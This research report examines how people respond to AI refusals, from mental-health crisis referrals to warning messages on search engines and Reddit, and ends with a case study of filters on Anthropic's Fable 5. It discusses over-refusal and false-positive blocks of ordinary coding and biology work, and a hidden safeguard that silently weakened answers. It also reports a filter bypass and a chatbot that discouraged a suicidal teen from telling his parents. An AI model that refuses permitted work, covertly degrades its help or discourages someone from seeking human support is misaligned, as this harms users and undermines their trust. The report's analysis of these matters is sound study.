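Qin and colleagues came closer to asking about behavior. They counted a writer as accepting a refusal if the writer was willing to reflect on it instead of ignoring it or working around it, for example by using another AI system. But the writers expressed this willingness in an interview, after reading at least 18 refusals and with no piece to finish that day. A writer who calls a refusal thought-provoking in an interview might still switch to another chatbot when facing a deadline.

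A company could answer many of these questions with a simple experiment that randomly varies the wording of refusals. Unlike randomizing whether to refuse, this would not require answering risky requests on purpose. Developers of apps built on another company's model could do it too, since they can write their own block messages. Either could show some users a refusal with a reason and others one without, then count how many in each group retry, attempt a jailbreak, start a new chat, file an appeal or return the following week.

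The most useful comparison would be between two partial answers that contain the same information, only one of which includes a notice that something was left out. This would show how much users' satisfaction depends on hiding the omission, and whether users who know about it find a better way to get what they need. If both versions kept the same number of users, companies would have little commercial reason to omit the notice.

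## Refusals to people in distress

People talk to chatbots about grief, loneliness and thoughts of suicide, and a refusal in the middle of such a conversation can feel like rejection. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, such as therapists and psychiatrists. The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

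The survey participants read examples of refusals and rated their psychological effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Together, the two groups rated long-term effects (4.07) more favorably than short-term effects (3.49).

These averages are weak evidence. Only 13 of the 32 users had themselves been refused while seeking support. The examples came mostly from news stories and Reddit posts, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences than good ones. Individual ratings also varied so much that the gap between users and professionals could easily be due to chance. The interviews are more informative about what can go wrong, but six users are too few to show how often it does.

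### Before the refusal

Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five phases: what the user expects, what triggers the refusal, how the message is worded, where it sends the user for help, and what happens afterwards.

High expectations can make a refusal hurt more. One man had read newspaper articles about people talking to chatbot characters, and everyone he knew described wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think of it as a friend, and when it refused to discuss something, he reacted with "how dare you?" Therapists reduce this kind of shock by telling new patients when they would have to break confidentiality. Users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits early too.

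A refusal can result from a misunderstanding. Another man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, though a couple had not when he was young. He was only talking about getting older, but the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. After that, he felt that the model was no longer on his side and worried about what would happen to the things he had told it.

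He would have preferred the model to check what he meant. One professional said that when a patient mentions suicide, clinicians check by asking about plans, intent and access to means, and become more concerned with each worrying answer. A chatbot could ask similar questions before deciding how to respond, but it would then collect even more sensitive information.

### Soft refusals and blame

The users distinguished hard refusals, which plainly say no, from soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere while appearing to continue it. One woman, who often talks to chatbots while managing a disability, said soft refusals can seem gentler to newcomers. But she had learned to spot their stock phrases, and felt these polluted the voice of something meant to support her. She preferred hard refusals because she at least knew something she had written had triggered the system.

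Her experience suggests a limit to the rating experiments, in which people strongly preferred replies that didn't mention declining. Participants saw only a couple of replies from each chatbot, so they had no time to become suspicious of its tone. But another user didn't share her preference and heard a "corporate" message in hard refusals. Both kinds of refusal could make people feel they had lost the chatbot's support.

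Whether a refusal blamed the user mattered because users often took refusals as judgments of whether they had done something wrong. One woman preferred hard refusals but still felt ashamed when the AI told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

The same woman liked a message in which the companion app Replika apologised that it was still learning to talk about the subject. This puts the fault with the system, but it would be misleading if the model could discuss the subject and the company had forbidden it. Another user suggested that the chatbot say it can make mistakes and doesn't want to hurt her by making one. That wording avoids blaming the user and is closer to the real reason for many of these refusals.

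### Why a helpline number can feel like a dismissal

Many refusals end with a crisis referral, an instruction to contact a helpline or a professional. In the United States the helpline is usually 988, the national suicide and crisis line. The woman with a disability was afraid to call it because the police might come to her home and because 988 had checked her location before. The man who got the model's advice to see a doctor felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see one.

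A larger survey helps explain these reactions. For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently had concerns about their mental health and had turned to AI for support. Of these, 71% were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62%), and 21% feared what might happen if they told a professional. A refusal that offers only a phone number doesn't address these concerns, or those of the participant who worried that going into hospital would leave a husband with Alzheimer's disease without care.

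Most participants didn't object to the crisis hotline number itself. When participants ranked six possible replies to someone considering suicide, the favorite was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. They disagreed much more about connecting the person to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

People at higher risk were less keen on being sent elsewhere. Varadarajan and colleagues compared how participants ranked the three replies that offered resources or a handover with how they ranked the three that continued the conversation. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores favor resources or a handover, people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30. Those with at least two signs of higher risk averaged +0.07, which is almost no preference.

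### What users did afterwards

The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend later decided that it had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow. Another user came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but "still felt like nobody could help me". A third moved from ChatGPT to Gemini, which gave her some guidance but couldn't go as deep as she wanted.

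*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can isolate a person in distress and so increase the physical danger it was supposed to prevent. The paper's interviews make the isolation believable, but they don't show how often a refusal leads to physical harm.

### Why professionals still refer people on

The professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed generally supported crisis referrals despite these drawbacks. One cited the principle of doing no harm, saying that nobody can predict how a distressed person will interpret what a chatbot writes, so deferring to a human is safest. Another said that a professional, unlike a chatbot, can observe a patient's mood.

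They thought referrals could do harm. One said a bare crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". A psychologist said her patients also get angry when she has to report that they are in danger, but she can try to repair the relationship afterwards. She doubted a chatbot could. She still favored referral, because a user might misinterpret any other reply too.

A bad reply can do severe harm. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. Cases like this are a strong reason for chatbots to encourage human contact, but a weaker reason for them to give a phone number and end the conversation, because that protects people only if they then get help.

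### Whether people use crisis referrals

No published study seems to have measured how many people contact a helpline after a modern AI chatbot refers them to one. Zuromski and colleagues, who work at the American helpline Crisis Text Line, found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend. AI companies have data on how many users click helpline links, but outside researchers can't get it.

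*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 adults about a time when they had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept suggesting it. One participant found the repeated suggestion frustrating and went to sleep. But 60% did something else that crisis experts recommend: 22% used a coping technique, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Only four of the 53 described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, so many may not have thought a helpline was meant for them.

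In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% of participants had seen AI suggest professional or crisis support. These suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a sizeable effect. Participants who had seen AI suggest contacting a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. AI's suggestion may have helped, but people with supportive friends may also mention them more, making the chatbot more likely to suggest contacting them.

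Uptake of helpline referrals can also be low. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* includes an American study of people who had called a helpline while suicidal or in crisis. Of the callers referred to mental health care, 44% used it. These callers had already chosen to speak to a stranger about their crisis, so a chatbot user who wanted to avoid that might be even less likely to follow a referral.

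### Changing the form of the offer

Two randomised trials tested whether people are more likely to use a helpline if the referral addresses their reason for avoiding it. Neither used a modern language model.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied Koko, a peer-support app with a simple bot that users answered mostly by pressing buttons. The app showed a list of crisis resources to everyone whose post suggested a crisis, and asked a random half of them how likely they were to use it. Those who were reluctant could choose from a menu of common worries and read a short reply to each. Users who feared a police visit, for example, read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

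The second trial, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts through a self-test on the Dutch helpline's website. Each gave a reason for not wanting to call. Half then read a message addressing that reason, with quotes from counsellors and someone who had sought help, and the rest read general advice.

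| Trial | What the researchers measured | Standard referral | Referral that addressed the person's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koko | Said they had used a crisis resource | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Dutch helpline | Clicked a link to the helpline | 35.7% | 33.1% |

The improvement on Koko was statistically significant, but only 41% of participants answered the follow-up survey, and their answers may not have been accurate. If nobody who ignored the survey used a resource, the true rates were 16% and 21%. The small difference in the Dutch trial could be due to chance. Its tailored message made people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later, but it produced no more clicks. A study that measured only intentions would have counted the message as a success.

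Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the Dutch trial, about a third of those who finished clicked the link, whichever message they had read. The trial's format may explain some of the difference, since it asked participants about their reluctance and ended with a choice between a helpline button and an exit button. But the comparison is rough, because the participants had volunteered for a study and more than a third dropped out before the end.

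Another automated tool had less success. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* reports that no participant said in the follow-up survey that they had used a crisis resource, although three reported using one in separate daily surveys. The most common reasons for not using one were that participants didn't think it would help (46% of responses) and that they had handled the problem themselves (42%).

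Current chatbots rarely ask why someone is reluctant to seek outside help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots with a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every referral. The first reply included a referral in 99.7% of conversations. After the user started declining, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

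The chatbots differed greatly in how long they kept recommending outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first "no", while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. But Claude asked about the user's safety in every reply during this phase, and Gemini did so in only 2% of its replies. It isn't clear which approach is better, because the test involved no real people who could have gone on to seek help. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and safety features that consumer apps may add.

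### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to provide crisis referrals. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill gives Replika and Character.AI as examples of companion chatbots and contrasts them with general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must also tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled.

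From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025). People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The duty addresses a real problem. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots rarely offered crisis resources unless the user asked. But the duty also gives companies a reason to use the same message for everyone, because it is easy to prove in court that a company left out a hotline number, and a company that gives the number coldly or at the wrong moment has still made a referral. Tang and colleagues warn that such laws may favor standard messages that are easy to defend legally over ones that suit the user's situation.

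This effect is still a prediction. Nearly all the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested named a specific crisis resource in their first reply, but the test doesn't show whether the law was the reason. The duty to notify also allows a better message. An operator could acknowledge what the person said, offer a choice between calling and texting, and ask what makes either difficult. The annual count wouldn't show whether this worked, because it records how many referrals were issued, not whether people used them. Operators could publish the share of users who open a helpline link, which would give some evidence of use without identifying anyone.

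## What warnings and explanations did on search engines and social platforms

Studies of AI refusals seldom record what people do afterwards. Search engines and social platforms have warned users and explained removals for much longer, and researchers have counted the searches, clicks and posts that followed. In some of these studies, messages were assigned at random, so the researchers could measure their effect. Much of the work on warnings concerns searches for child sexual abuse material, where Google has shown a warning since 2013.

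### Warnings on a decoy website

In 2017, a team led by Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, opened a fitness website aimed at young Australian men. Visitors didn't know they were in a study. Alongside real articles on diet and muscle, the site ran some fake advertisements, including one for "barely legal" pornography, which the researchers used as a lawful stand-in for abuse material. Some of the men who clicked on that advertisement went straight to the entrance page of the supposed pornography site, while others first saw a full-screen warning that they had to dismiss. Anyone who then clicked "enter" got a maintenance notice.

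In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) compared four warnings with no warning among 419 visitors. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of crime prevention research, every warning began by saying that the women were just above legal age but might look younger. Each then added one sentence about harm to the viewer, harm to the women, police tracing of internet addresses, or possible arrest.

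In a second experiment, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, 2022) used a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman.

| Fake site | Message | Clicked "enter" |
|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography | None | 73% |
| "Barely legal" pornography | Harm (the weaker of two messages) | 62% |
| "Barely legal" pornography | Police may trace users | 50% |
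| "Barely legal" pornography | Viewing may be illegal | 48% |
| Picture sharing | None | 60% |
| Picture sharing | Sharing images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 43% |
| Picture sharing | The same text, with an animation of an arrest | 38% |

Warnings about legal risk clearly worked. The harm warnings had smaller effects that could have been chance. This doesn't prove that legal risk is the better subject for a warning, because the gap between the best legal warning and the weaker harm warning is 14 points, with a margin of error of about 15.

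A warning doesn't need to contain a threat to turn visitors away. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, a later paper from the same project, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) tested messages that pointed visitors to confidential help. Between 35% and 47% of warned visitors clicked "enter", compared with about three-quarters of those who saw no warning. A deterrent message had the lowest rate, but the rates for the therapeutic messages were not much higher.

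Part of the effect may come from the interruption. Warned visitors could leave at the warning or at the entrance page, while the others could leave only at the entrance page. In the picture-sharing experiment, 45% of the men who saw the text warning went no further than the warning screen. Those who continued were at least as likely to click "enter" as men who had seen no warning (78% against 64%). A blank screen with an exit button might also have led some men to leave, but no group saw one. The researchers also couldn't tell whether men who left went to a real site instead.

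### Warnings on real searches

Pornhub began warning UK users who searched for banned terms in early 2021. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that used prewritten replies to direct them to Stop It Now, a confidential helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined about 2.2 million browsing sessions in which a user triggered at least one warning. In 82% of those sessions, the user triggered only one warning.

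It is unclear how much of this was deterrence, because the researchers had no data from before the warning to show how many users would have stopped after one such search anyway. Some banned terms were ambiguous, and a person who typed one by accident had no reason to repeat it. Returning in a private browser window also counted as a new session.

Turning the chatbot off for four weeks in 2023 provided a better test. In July 2021, with only the warning in place, 0.101% of searches triggered it. The rate was 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot running, and 0.088% in July 2023, with the chatbot off. These rates are consistent with a modest effect of the chatbot, but they were measured a year apart, and Pornhub had changed the warning's wording twice shortly before the 2023 test. After the chatbot came back, the rate did not differ significantly from the rate with only the warning, though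 the researchers had only a few weeks of data. The Internet Watch Foundation's *rethink chatbot evaluation* page states that the warning and chatbot reduced these searches, but the data can't establish that.

Google's data allow a stronger comparison. In February 2025, Google replaced a message about reporting abuse material with one about the consequences of looking for it, and added prominent links to confidential help. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, measured how often people made another such search in the same session. They compared nine countries that got the new message with five where Google showed no message before or after:

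effect = (after − before, countries with the new message) − (after − before, other countries).

In a hypothetical case where repeat searching fell from 40% to 35% of sessions in the first group and from 40% to 39% in the second, the effect would be −5 − (−1) = −4 points. The actual estimate was −3.8 points, with an interval from −5.0 to −2.6, or −5.6 points with only European countries included. Both estimates measure the improvement over the old message, so the full effect of having a warning could be larger.

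The method assumes that the two groups of countries would otherwise have changed in the same way, but news can make that assumption false. In March 2025, Danish police arrested a former politician over abuse material. The researchers think that curious people in Denmark, one of the comparison countries, then made single searches about the case, which temporarily hid part of the effect. Google also changed the wording, links and layout at the same time, so the study can't show which of them mattered. Several of the researchers work for Google.

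### When the wording changed clicks but not searches

The largest randomised test of wording produced a more mixed result. Ahmia is a search engine for the dark web, which people reach through Tor, software that hides their identity. It blocks searches containing banned terms and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues rotated eight warnings and a neutral description of the programme for 70 days in 2025 (*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, 2026). On every tenth day, each blocked search showed a randomly chosen message.

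On those days, 12.2% of the neutral messages led to a click on the help link. All eight warnings had higher click rates. The best warning told users that searching for and viewing such images adds to the harm to children. Its odds ratio of 1.76 implies that roughly 20% of these messages led to a click. Warnings about legal consequences and about the user's ability to change came next, and warnings about shame and anxiety came last.

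People's ratings in an earlier study did not predict this ranking. Participants had judged messages about self-control and distress the most likely to make someone seek help, but in the field, messages about distress did worst and messages about harm did best. The raters and the searchers were different people.

The wording did not detectably change how many searches contained banned terms. A warning about arrest is less believable on Tor, where tracing a user is very hard. Dark web users may also be more determined than Google users. Ahmia's banned searches had already fallen by 58% between 2017 and 2024, so users who were easily deterred may have left.

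The test could also have missed an effect. Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so the researchers compared whole days. If a warning on Monday stopped someone from searching on Tuesday, the comparison attributed the drop to Tuesday's message. Even within a day, the estimates for some messages were too imprecise to rule out a fall of around a tenth. Every banned search led to some message, so the study doesn't show what would happen without one.

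Interviews with people arrested for viewing abuse images gave less encouraging results. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants had never seen an online warning, and those who had closed the page, clicked back or carried on. But the study included only people who went on to offend, so it left out anyone whom a warning had stopped.

### Explanations for removed posts on Reddit

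On Reddit, volunteer moderators remove posts that break their community's rules and sometimes leave a comment explaining why. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed a sample of 32 million posts and found that users who got an explanation were less likely to have a later post removed. The researchers concluded that teaching people the rules can work better for a community than punishing them.

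However, the moderators chose which users got an explanation. They may have explained more often to newcomers who had made an honest mistake, and those users might have improved without one. Communities that explain their removals may also have clearer rules.

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a companion survey, asked Reddit users about a removal they had experienced. Of the participants, 37% did not understand why their post was removed, and 29% expressed some frustration. Those who had read the rules or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. The survey measured attitudes rather than behavior, and people who read the rules may be more cooperative to begin with.

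Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million removal messages from 2021 to 2025. They estimated how likely each user was to post much less afterwards, to keep having posts removed, or to do neither, which they call compliance. Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more repeat removals, especially when the post was harmful or illegal, while messages that explained cause and effect were associated with fewer. This complicates the advice to explain more, since longer explanations may lead to more repeat removals and better-reasoned ones to fewer. In Chatbot Arena votes, by contrast, longer refusals were more popular.

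Moderators may write longer messages to the users who cause the most trouble, which would produce the same pattern even if length had no effect. The data also include only removals with a message, so they can't show whether an explanation is better than no message.

Zhou and colleagues also found that users complied more after a message from a bot than after one from a person or a shared team account. They suggest that people take automated messages less personally. But bots and people handled different cases. About 55% of bot messages concerned the user's account, compared with 15% of messages from personal accounts. A user whose account is too new to post, for example, has broken no rule of conduct and only needs to wait.

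The bots' advantage persisted within each type of violation, so the mix of violation types doesn't explain all of it. But even within one type, bots probably catch the obvious cases and leave the disputed ones to people. To isolate the effect of the sender, an experiment would have to send the same message about the same kind of post and vary only the sender's name.

### Asking people to reconsider

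In early 2021, Twitter tested a message that appeared before users posted a reply and let them decide whether to send it. The test enrolled 219,052 people who were about to post a reply that an algorithm had scored as offensive. A random half posted as usual. The others saw their reply again and were asked whether they wanted to review it, with buttons to send, edit or delete it.

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports that when a prompt appeared before a reply was posted, users sent the reply unchanged 69% of the time, edited it 22% of the time and deleted it 9% of the time. Over six weeks, the group that saw prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies per person. Their total number of replies did not fall, so the prompts don't seem to have driven people out of conversations.

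Many of the edits left the insult in place. The researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals:

- 37 had become less offensive.
- 60 were equally offensive. In 23 of these the user had changed nothing of substance, and in 18 they had disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks.
- 3 had become more offensive.

The disguised words could have distorted the main result because the same algorithm triggered the prompt and counted the offensive replies. If it missed words written with asterisks, the count would fall without the replies becoming any kinder. Some of the improvement was real, since human reviewers judged 34% of the edited replies inoffensive, compared with 5% of a sample of replies that met the conditions for a prompt.

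The prompt also seems to have affected later replies. Compared with the other group, 4.3% fewer people wrote a second reply that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote at least five. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 20%, but its own counts don't support that.) Each further prompt had less effect than the one before, with people deleting 11% of their replies at the first prompt and a smaller share each time after that.

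Pornhub's chatbot also produced fewer requests for help over time, perhaps because the same people kept seeing it. In *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology*, a study of an app that blocks abuse material, some interviewees wanted to be able to change the block message so they would not become "numb" to it.

### Why a message might change behavior

A message may work by teaching users the rule. If so, its effect should last, extend to other posts the rule covers, and be small for people who already knew the rule. Katsaros and colleagues cite two studies that support this explanation. Tyler and colleagues found that people who received information about the rules in the week after a removal had fewer later posts removed. Matias found that displaying the rules of Reddit's science community made newcomers more likely to follow them. The Matias study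 is especially useful because newcomers could learn the rules without first having a post removed.

Fear of being identified should matter most where the threat is believable. Consistent with this, the warning about police tracing worked on an ordinary website, while the legal warnings on Ahmia did not reduce searches. But the two studies also differ in their users and in what they measured. The therapeutic warnings worked without an explicit threat, but even a friendly message tells users that somebody has noticed the search, so some fear may remain.

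Twitter's prompt contained no threat and little information about the rules, yet some people changed their minds after seeing it. If they only needed a pause to think, a neutral interruption should work nearly as well as a warning. But a pause alone would not explain why people wrote fewer offensive replies later. Katsaros and colleagues also expected people to regret and delete fewer posts after sending them, but found no such change.

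People may also cooperate because they feel the service treated them fairly. The Reddit survey links explanations to perceived fairness, but people usually also learn the rule from an explanation. To isolate the effect of fairness, researchers would have to give two groups the same information and vary only how respectfully the message is worded, or whether it offers a way to object.

One experiment could separate all four mechanisms by randomly assigning each user to one of these messages and keeping them in that group:

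| Message | Compare with | Mechanism it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The block alone | – | – |
| A neutral notice and a short delay | The block alone | Pause for thought |
| The notice, the delay and the rule | The neutral notice | Learning the rule |
| The rule, and a statement that the service has recorded the request | The rule | Fear of being identified |
| The rule, in respectful wording that invites an objection | The rule | Fair treatment |

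The researchers should also check how people behave a week later, when they make a different request under the same rule. Any effect of being made to pause should have worn off by then, but people should still know the rule. None of the studies above included all these comparisons, so the evidence that messages can change behavior is stronger than the evidence for why they do.

### How far this applies to AI refusals

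Most of the warnings were shown to people about to do something plainly illegal or close to it, so fewer repeat attempts counted as success. But users refused by a chatbot have often asked an ambiguous or harmless question. If the message leads them to give up, it makes the mistaken refusal worse.

The hypothetical filter from the start of this report blocked 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. If one in ten blocked users would retry, whatever their purpose, and a stern warning halved that share, the warning would prevent about five harmful retries and 250 harmless ones. A company that measured only the fall in retries would consider the warning a success.

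Stern wording can also frighten people who did nothing wrong. Some of those who called Stop It Now after a warning were panicking about being on a watch list or going to jail. Messages to Pornhub's chatbot included "i did nothing wrong". Some who wrote this may have been lying, but others may have typed a banned term innocently, and both got the same warning.

Retrying is also easier with a chatbot, because the user can try again in seconds with no other person watching, whereas a Reddit user who posts again faces the same moderators. Fear of being identified could still have some effect when a service requires an account, since the company can link a person's requests.

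The evidence from Reddit on explanations applies best to refusals that the user can fix. Someone whose post has the wrong kind of title can correct the title, and a nurse whose question about a drug dose looks suspicious can say what it is for. But some people may use a precise reason for a refusal to disguise their request, much as some Twitter users added asterisks.

Twitter's prompt is also a reason for chatbots to try asking before refusing, and not only in conversations about mental health. A chatbot could invite the user to explain their purpose or narrow the request before deciding whether to answer. Unlike a Twitter user, a chatbot user couldn't overrule the system, but an attacker could make up a good purpose.

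An AI company that assigned its messages at random would avoid the main weakness of the Reddit studies, which is that different moderators write different messages to different offenders. It would also need people to review a sample of the blocked requests, and to count retries separately for harmful and harmless ones. The best message would reduce retries of harmful requests and help people with harmless ones get an answer.

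## Showing a block, hiding it, or answering with a weaker model

A block message can influence only the people who see it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, most of its filters displayed a notice when triggered, but one safeguard weakened answers without notifying users. Anthropic dropped the hidden safeguard within days, after explaining why it had chosen to hide it.

### What happens when a filter fires

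Suppose someone using the Claude app asks Fable 5 for an exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what follows:

1. A filter checks the request, along with everything else the model has read, and fires.
2. The system sends the same request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model with safeguards of its own.
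3. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply names Opus 4.8.
4. The conversation stays with Opus 4.8 until the user selects Fable 5 again.

Questions about virology or drug design are rerouted in the same way, but to Opus 5. At launch, Opus 4.8 handled both subjects. The current rules also apply to Fable 5.1, a later version.

Someone who asks one question about toxicology and then returns to planning a holiday gets the weaker model for the holiday planning too. Switching back to the stronger model may not help while the toxicology question is still in the conversation.

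The loss in quality from switching to the second model depends on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, includes results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computing tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts and scored 84.3% overall. Mythos 5, the same model without the filters, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%.

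If the fallbacks caused the whole 3.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they lowered the success rate in the affected attempts by about 18 points (3.7 ÷ 0.209), though some of the gap may be chance. If the filter had stopped those attempts instead, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, so the fallback was better than no answer.

### What developers and their users see

Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they turn it on. The stop code comes in a response that otherwise looks successful, so software that checks only for errors will miss the block.

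With fallback turned on, the response names the model that answered and marks where it took over. If the filter fires while an answer is streaming to the user, the fallback model continues from the existing text, so one reply can come from two models. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later messages in that conversation straight to the fallback model. Those replies name the model but have no marker, because no filter fired on them.

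Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 says "all fallbacks are transparent", but the notice it describes appears in Claude's own apps. In another company's app, the developer may know about a fallback while the user does not.

### How often the filters fire

Published percentages for Anthropic's filters measure different things. Anthropic's launch figure is the share of sessions with at least one fallback, which it put at under 5%. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports the same figure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index.

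| Figure | What it counts | Which safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions | Fable 5's visible filters at launch |
| About 8% | Tasks in Artificial Analysis's index | Fable 5's visible filters before launch |
| 20.9% | Attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks | Fable 5's visible filters |
| 0.05% | Requests | A separate filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| 0.03% | Traffic (an estimate) | Fable 5's hidden safeguard |

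The two test figures are probably higher than the session figure because tests contain more difficult technical work than ordinary conversations do. The session figure is also much higher than the share of requests that trigger a filter. If a session has 20 requests, and each has the same independent chance *p* of triggering one, then

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.26%.

Blocks cluster in certain kinds of work, so this conversion is rough. None of the figures in the table is a false-positive rate.

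### Changes to the filters since launch

After the Amazon researchers got around the cybersecurity filter, the US government put export controls on the model on June 12, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until July 1. The model returned with a stricter filter, which later became looser.

The filter seems to have particularly affected programmers who work in C, C++ and Rust. *False Positives* reports that words such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" in a prompt or project file could trigger it. "Unsafe" is a standard Rust keyword, so many ordinary programs contain it. Some programmers could not even get Fable 5 to look for unused lines of code. Axios reported fewer cybersecurity interventions for some users in September, but Anthropic still warns on its help page that people doing routine security work should expect high fallback rates.

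The biology filter improved more clearly. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, described harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained it on new examples. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology should now rarely cause a fallback.

Anthropic measured an 85% fall in biology fallbacks but doesn't publish how many were justified and how many were mistakes, so the fall in mistakes is unknown. If 10 of every 100 fallbacks were justified before the change and the new filter still catches all 10, five of the remaining 15 are mistakes. Mistakes would then have fallen from 90 to five, or by 94%. If 15 were justified and the filter still catches them all, no mistakes remain.

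The split also depends on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic still deliberately blocks dual-use biology, although it acknowledges that this includes a lot of good medicine. It gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A chemist with a legitimate request about similar work today could be blocked, and Anthropic would consider the block correct.

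### The hidden safeguard

A passage in the original 319-page system card for Fable 5 disclosed a safeguard against requests that could help build frontier AI models, such as requests to design the systems that train them or the chips they run on. Unlike the cybersecurity and biology filters, this safeguard let Fable 5 answer but made the answer less effective, without notifying the user. Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage, and the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted it the day after launch in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

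*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes text saying that the safeguard could alter the prompt before the model read it, use "steering vectors" to shift the model's internal activity as it ran, or change the model's behavior with a small amount of extra training. Early prototypes were crude enough to cause repeated reasoning failures, which were accompanied by signs of distress. Anthropic says the released version did not cause those signs.

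Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also stop people who ignored the terms.

The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a few customers could have met it often. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been about 3%.

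Critics objected to the covert limits within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, calling the loss of access "in an under the table fashion" appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research and so gain power over everyone else.

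Only some of these complaints concern secrecy. Howard's would apply equally to an open refusal. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls the disclosure the damaging part of the model's safety story. The LessWrong version of *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends Anthropic's right to restrict this work but still calls the hidden method a serious mistake.

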